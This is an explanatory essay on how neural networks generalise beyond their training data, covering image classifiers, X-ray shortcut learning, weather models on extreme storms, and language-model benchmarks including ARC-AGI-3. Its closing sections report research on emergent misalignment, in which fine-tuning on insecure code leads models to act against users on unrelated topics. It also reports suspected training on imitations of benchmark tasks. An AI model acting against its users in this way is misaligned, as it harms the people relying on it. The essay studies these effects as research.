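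Removing near-copies of a sketch still leaves thousands of other sketches. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed whole styles, so that one training set contained only natural photographs. CLIP models trained on it did much worse on renditions, and they concluded that training examples in the same style account for a significant part of CLIP's success.

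The two results are compatible. A network trained on many sketches can apply what it learned to quite different sketches, so it is doing more than looking up stored answers, but training on photographs alone doesn't give it this ability. The experiments show which training data is responsible, but not which features the network learned from it.

Larger collections also don't remove the link between an object and its usual surroundings if that link holds across the web. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises researchers' tendency to assume that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. This assumption is even less justified in medicine, where the images come from a limited number of hospitals.

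### Chest X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used about 158,000 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and Indiana University. It measured a network's performance as the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. This is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

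A network trained to detect pneumonia on NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new images from those two sources but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The researchers suspected that a network could do well just by identifying an image's source, because about 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, without examining the lungs, would have scored 0.861.

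A network trained to identify an image's source was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two sources. Maps of the areas that influenced its answer highlighted, among other things, the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image to indicate left and right.

An image's source can be identified from the image, but the pneumonia network may not have used it. To test this, the researchers built training sets in which they controlled how common pneumonia was at each source. When it was ten times as common at one source as at the other, the networks did better on new images from the same mixture than when it was equally common at both. The improvement didn't carry over to images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the source as a shortcut, but the experiment doesn't show which of the many details that can reveal an image's source they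 relied on.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so an image's source almost determined its diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks on such data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The networks were nearly perfect on new images from the same collections but much worse on images from other hospitals.

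They went further than Zech and colleagues in identifying the features. They mapped the pixels that most influenced the predictions, and used image-generating networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. Both methods highlighted text and markers at the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders, as well as the lungs. Editing some of these regions directly changed the predictions. We can therefore say fairly specifically that the networks had extracted real patterns in the training data that indicated where and how each X-ray was taken.

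Shortcuts are harder to find when a study has more hospitals and better-matched patients. In 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues tested models on chest X-rays, among other data. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, or with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at a second, even though their average performance there was good.

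The study identifies the patients for whom the models fail, which helps a hospital decide when to trust a diagnosis, but it doesn't identify the feature responsible. That feature could be an irrelevant mark on the film. It could also be the patients' age, since Marzyeh Ghassemi's group, which carried out the study, had earlier found that models can link age, sex and race to medical findings. Choosing between such explanations would require an intervention like DeGrave and colleagues' edits.

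### Storms stronger than any in training

In weather forecasting, new data may be more extreme than the training data. A neural weather model learns from decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. The most destructive storms are rare, and a future storm may be stronger than any in the training data.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is possible but too rare to appear in the training data. The team trained several versions of a model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data and another with every tropical cyclone in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-point scale, removed. They then tested both on Category 5 cyclones from 2018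 to 2023.

Both versions forecast the world's weather about equally well overall, so their average scores did not reveal a difference. But the version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. It predicted that a storm would come but greatly underestimated its strength. What it had learned from weaker cyclones did not extend to stronger ones.

In two other versions, the researchers removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions still had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that region. The model must therefore have learned something about strong cyclones that holds in more than one place, although its inputs implicitly reveal the location and it could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

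Because the researchers chose what to remove, we know the missing storms caused the failure. The experiment doesn't show which feature inside the network stops working, or whether the network lacks a feature for very strong storms. It also covers only one model and one type of extreme. Sun and colleagues expect similar results from other models that learn in a similar way, but say other kinds of extreme weather need their own tests.

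In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhongwei Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) compared several leading neural models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with a conventional forecasting system based on the equations of physics. They tested the models, without retraining them, on heat, cold and wind that broke local records. The neural models are often better at ordinary forecasts, but the conventional system made smaller errors on the records at nearly every forecast length. The neural models predicted temperatures that were too low for record heat and too high for record cold, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the record by a wider margin.

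Part of this pattern comes from selecting days because they were extreme, since any imperfect forecast tends to underestimate how extreme such days are. But that applies to the conventional system too, so it doesn't explain why the neural models did worse. The pattern suggests that their predictions are pulled back towards the range of the training data, though comparing forecast errors can't identify which learned features are responsible.

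## Tests of language models on unfamiliar tasks

Sun and colleagues could remove every strong cyclone from their weather model's training data because they had the whole archive. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial language model. Its developers train it on much of the public internet and then on further data that they rarely publish, so outsiders usually can't check whether a test question, or one very like it, was in the training data.

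### What counts as unfamiliar

A question held out of fine-tuning may still be familiar to the model from pretraining. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning a language model on the identifiers of terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of what genes do, with some terms held out. Afterwards, the model gave the right identifier for 5.8% of the held-out terms it had previously got wrong. The identifiers are largely arbitrary numbers, so it could hardly have worked them out from the others. It was much more likely to succeed on a term if, before fine-tuning, it had occasionally produced the right identifier when the researchers made its output more random. Fine-tuning seems to have brought out facts the model had partly learned in pretraining.

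A model can also have trained on problems similar to a test problem without having seen the test problem itself. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI. Each task in the first two benchmarks shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The foundation keeps the official test tasks private, but developers can have a model generate similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. After training on millions of such puzzles, the model may have practised one that closely resembles a private task.

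*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third benchmark, argues that this has happened, whether by accident or on purpose. Its evidence includes a passage of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3. The prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, but the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours the benchmark assigns to those numbers. This is good evidence that ARC data was in the training set, but it doesn't show how much that data raised the model's score.

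For the third benchmark, the foundation used a practical test of novelty. Two games counted as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. For example, if each separate solution takes 300 lines, the pair fails if a single program of 300 lines or fewer solves both games. This is close to Dennett's test for a pattern, because a shared rule makes the joint description shorter. However, the test compares the new games with one another, and nobody can apply it to a training set they can't see.

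Researchers therefore alter known problems, invent new ones, or train small models on data they control. None of these methods gives a lasting answer. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) describes a game of cat and mouse: once models master one benchmark, researchers build another to expose new weaknesses.

### Mathematics problems with new numbers

GSM8K contains more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only the four basic operations. It is so widely used that its test questions may be in models' training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the test questions into templates with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each, making 50 test sets of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them.

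Most models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the model's range of scores on the new versions. This would be explained if the original questions had leaked into the training data. But the 21 results are not independent, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If the numbers in those questions happened to be slightly easier, most models would show the same drop. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested.

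Mirzadeh and colleagues also stress how much each model's score varied between the 50 sets, with the best and worst scores differing by more than 12 points for one model and about 15 for another. They consider this a sign of fragile reasoning, but it is weak evidence. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart. Scores would vary as much for a student who understood the method but made careless mistakes on a fifth of the questions.

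Their experiment with irrelevant information is more convincing. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding such clauses lowered every model's score, by up to 65%, and even the score of o1-preview, a model built for reasoning, fell significantly. Showing Llama 3 8B eight worked solutions to other versions of the same question didn't help.

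Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training problems contained only the information needed to solve them. If so, the feature "use every number in the question" was a shortcut that was useful in training but failed when someone added a number that didn't matter.

These results are for models from 2024, and today's models are much better at mathematics. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship since September 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems. A model that can do this has clearly learned more than the surface form of school exercises. But a high score on hard, carefully worded problems doesn't show how often an irrelevant clause will mislead a model on easy ones.

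### Small models with known training data

Researchers who train a model from scratch know exactly what it has seen. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their models transformed short strings of letters using two operations. The first moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so MATH becomes ZNGU. The second moves the first letter to the end, so MATH becomes ATHM. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the string after each one.

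When the test problems used the same combinations as the training problems, the models got every chain right. The researchers then trained models on one or three of the four possible combinations and tested them on a combination left out of training.

| Training combinations | Test combination | Reasoning correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet twice; alphabet then rotate; rotate then alphabet | Rotate twice | 100% | 0.01% |
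| Alphabet then rotate; rotate then alphabet; rotate twice | Alphabet twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| Alphabet then rotate | Rotate then alphabet | 0% | 100% |

For "rotate twice", the models apparently wrote the correct first step, ATHM, and then applied an operation that had followed it in training. The last row shows the opposite error. The two operations give the same result in either order (NGUZ), so a model that applies them in the only order it was trained on writes the wrong step but still gets the right answer, and checking only the answers would miss this error.

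After training on four-letter strings, the models also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters to get back to four. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and becomes unreliable even under moderate distribution shifts.

They also offer a theorem. If no single error costs more than B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

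loss on the new source ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ)/2n),

where n is the number of training examples and Δ measures how much the two sources differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). This adds little to the experiments. When the test combination never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, which is twice the largest possible loss. There is a more basic problem too. The formula is valid for a model chosen without using the n examples, but not for one trained on them. Networks that memorise 50,000 random labels have a training error of zero, and since Δ is zero for new images from the same source, the formula would put their error there below 1% (for δ = 0.01). It is actually about 90%.

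The experiments are clear, but it is uncertain how far their results apply to large models. A network trained on at most three combinations can do just as well by storing each procedure separately as by learning a general rule for combining operations. Large language models are trained on an enormous number of combinations, and as we saw with memorisation, a network trained on far more data than it can store has to find regularities. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their letter strings may not capture the richness of natural language.

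Part of their answer to this objection is that model size made little difference. Models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters behaved alike, and so did two existing language models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on the letter tasks. This gives their answer some support, but fine-tuning a large model on a few artificial procedures may teach it to follow just those procedures. It doesn't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar problem described in ordinary language.

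The models also learned the missing combination quickly once about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data was of the new kind. Zhao and colleagues take this as further evidence that performance depends on what the data covers. The quick learning also suggests that the models already had most of what they needed, rather like the Waterbirds networks that needed only a new last layer.

Another controlled test gave a less extreme result. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) took Pythia models, already trained on ordinary text, and fine-tuned them on facts about invented people, cities and countries. The training text stated each individual fact, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. The test questions required combining two of these facts about people for whom the training text had never done so. The models could answer none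 of these questions before fine-tuning. Afterwards, models with 160 million parameters answered 21% to 32% of them, and models with 410 million answered 30% to 54%.

Models of the same size differed only in the random seed used in pretraining, so the wide range is another case of underspecification. The researchers then trained weaker models to imitate the internal representations of stronger ones during fine-tuning. Imitation in late layers of the larger models raised one model's score from 28% to between 47% and 56%, about as high as the scores of the models it imitated. In an earlier layer, imitation helped little more than a control treatment that didn't involve another model. The experiment is direct evidence that the features left by pretraining affect how well a model handles new combinations, even when the later training data is identical.

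### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is an attempt to measure this ability in the largest models. It consists of 135 small, handmade computer games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can use up to five keys, press an undo button, or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win. Later levels require combining what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on very basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that some things are inside others.

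Twenty-five games are public. The foundation uses 55 others to test commercial models and reserves the remaining 55 for a competition. It deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics, so practising on the public set should help less than usual.

The score measures how efficiently a model completes levels, not the share of games it wins. If a person completes a level in h actions and the model does so in a actions, the model gets (h/a)² for that level, capped slightly above 1. A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, completing the first two as efficiently as a person earns 20% of the marks, and taking twice as many actions earns 5%.

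The foundation describes people as solving 100% of the games, but it had ten people try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them completed. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

The best commercial models started near zero and improved very quickly. These are their scores on the private games used for testing commercial models:

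| Model | Date | Score on the standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often noticed what an action did, such as rotating an object, without working out what it was for. They also mistook the new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and CoinRun, and wasted actions on rules that didn't apply. They were using patterns from their training data where those patterns no longer predicted anything, as an image classifier does when it labels a husky a wolf because there is snow in the background.

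A model could win a level without working out its rules. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions using the false theory that a click teleported its character. That level was consistent with both the false theory and the correct one, but the second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes, was consistent only with the correct one. The model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

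GPT-6 Astra did far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the notes the model wrote to itself as it played, which reduced each game to a compact code for the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and the next steps of its plan. With a different set-up, it scored 99.9% and, at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This contradicted the organisers' prediction that models would still need many more actions than people even when they could win.

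### Why the scores rose

The two figures for Astra come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models, which also preserve the model's private reasoning between actions and summarise long histories.

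| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Live Science describes the second harness as inaccessible to rival developers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports instead that the harness uses documented features any developer can call, which fits OpenAI's account of its public interface.

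Better use of context clearly explains part of the improvement. The network has the same weights in both columns, and therefore the same learned features, but different information reaches them. OpenAI had already found this with GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history became long, so the model repeatedly had to work out the game again. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. A similar effect may explain the odd result in the table that Astra did better in the standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. With none, it perhaps put more of its thinking into the notes that it could keep.

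Some harnesses add much more than memory. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games in a harness that had it write and test programs simulating each game. But a harness built with knowledge of some games may not help with others. In an earlier trial by the foundation, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on two games by itself. With a specially built harness, it scored 97.1% on one and still scored 0% on the other.

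Context can't explain the whole gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models themselves also differ, even if part of the difference is that Astra is better at taking notes. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. Astra also did better when both models could keep their reasoning and summarise their history, scoring 98.6% on the harder private games while Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public ones.

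One possible explanation is broader training. By the time Astra appeared, the public games had been available for months, and a company could have trained on thousands of imitations. The Decoder, a news site about AI, called targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible reasons for Claude Opus 5's gain, which Anthropic had not explained. The private games have different mechanics from the public ones, which rules out simple copying. Large-scale practice of the kind the foundation suspects on its earlier benchmarks is still possible, because a sufficiently varied set of invented games might cover the private mechanics too.

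The other possible explanation is that the model has learned more general features, such as ways of representing objects, rules and goals that work in many settings. Astra's results on unfamiliar games, and how efficiently it found their rules, are consistent with this. A model could also acquire such features through broad training, so both explanations could be true. But they predict different results on tasks unlike anything in the training data. If Astra has mainly practised small grid games, its advantage should shrink on other kinds of unfamiliar tasks.

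Some results suggest that the gain is uneven. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, matching GPT-5.6 Sol's score at the time. It did worse than Sol on some of the tests, including long-context reasoning. This is evidence against improvement on every task, but it doesn't show that the gain on ARC-AGI-3 is narrow, since a model can learn new rules more efficiently and still do worse on other tasks.

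An experiment like the one on CLIP, in which researchers removed whole styles of picture from the training data, would help. Someone would have to train two large models, one of them without any puzzle games in its training data, and compare them, which only the companies could do. ARC Prize regards Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The result does rule out the strong claim that language models can handle only close variations of their training data, unless "close" is stretched to include games whose rules a player has to discover.

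### Training that spreads too far

A pattern learned in training can fail on new inputs, but language models can also apply one where nobody wanted it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models then also behaved badly when asked questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's tendency to act against the user's interests is g + kc, where c is 1 if the user asks for code and 0 otherwise. Both g and k start at zero, and fine-tuning on insecure code raises the tendency on coding requests, g + k, to 4. Because every training example has c = 1, the loss has the same slope with respect to g and k, so each rises to 2.

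| | Tendency on coding requests | Tendency on other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0 | 0 |
| After fine-tuning on insecure code only | 4 | 2 |
| After fine-tuning on insecure code and harmless answers to other questions | 4 | 0 |

The first training set fits both "write bad code" and "act against the user", just as the CoinRun training levels fitted two goals because the coin was always at the end. In this example, the model learns half of each. The second training set has only one solution, g = 0 and k = 4.

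In the earlier cases of failed transfer, such as the X-ray networks at a new hospital, the learned feature no longer predicted the right answer. Here, the learned tendency does transfer, but to topics where it is unwanted. Testing the model on new coding requests from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model would do what it was trained to do. Making the model better at transferring what it learns wouldn't necessarily help either, since that could spread the unwanted tendency further.

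In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for something like g inside the models by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning. The changes on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts were moderately to highly similar and lay in overlapping sets of directions. The small model predicts this if fine-tuning strengthens something that all the prompts share. This is still a correlation, and changing those directions would better test whether they cause the bad answers.

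The same study found that the model's activations on the test questions alone, recorded before fine-tuning, could be used to predict how well aligned its later answers to them would be. So the effect is uneven partly because of features the model already had. The researchers also varied the learning schedule in one fine-tuning task to look for a solution that fitted the data equally well but spread less, and found none that was clearly better. In the small model, g = 0 and k = 4 also fits the insecure code perfectly, but gradient descent doesn't reach that solution unless something in the data favours it.

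The model's starting point can even reverse the effect of fine-tuning. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to copies of a model saved at different stages of pretraining. Some copies became measurably more misaligned and others became slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly between stages. The paper conjectures that the representations underlying the effect can suddenly break down and recover during pretraining. If this is right, a developer can't predict how far a tendency will spread from the fine-tuning data alone.

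### Predicting the spread before testing

Before releasing a fine-tuned model, developers want to know how it will behave, and several studies from 2026 have tried to predict this. The most regular result comes from *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026). The study fine-tuned models on answers that displayed a particular persona, or style of behaviour, in one subject area, then measured how often that persona appeared in other areas.

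Across several model families, the rates at which models showed the persona in different areas often lay on a straight line when plotted on the probit scale. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of pattern for image classifiers. Suppose the line has a slope of 1 and the rate on an unfamiliar subject is one standard deviation lower on this scale than the rate on a familiar one. A model that shows the persona in 84% of its answers on the familiar subject would show it in 50% on the unfamiliar one, and a model at 98% would be at about 85%. As with image classifiers, finding the line requires measurements in both areas.

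Predicting which other traits will change is harder. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) studied how fine-tuning a model on one behavioural tendency affects another. The researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast the changes, with and without various theories of how fine-tuning works. Its forecasts correlated with the actual changes at only about 0.21 to 0.35, and none of the theories clearly improved them. In one comparison, it predicted the direction of the change correctly 64% of the time, while models predicting the effects of their own fine-tuning were correct 60% of the time.

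Measuring how a different model changed after the same fine-tuning was more useful than any of these forecasts. So was instructing a model to show the first tendency and measuring what else changed, which requires no fine-tuning. But both methods were tested on tendencies that the researchers had already thought to measure. A developer who doesn't suspect that insecure code could affect answers about other subjects has no reason to include those subjects in the test.
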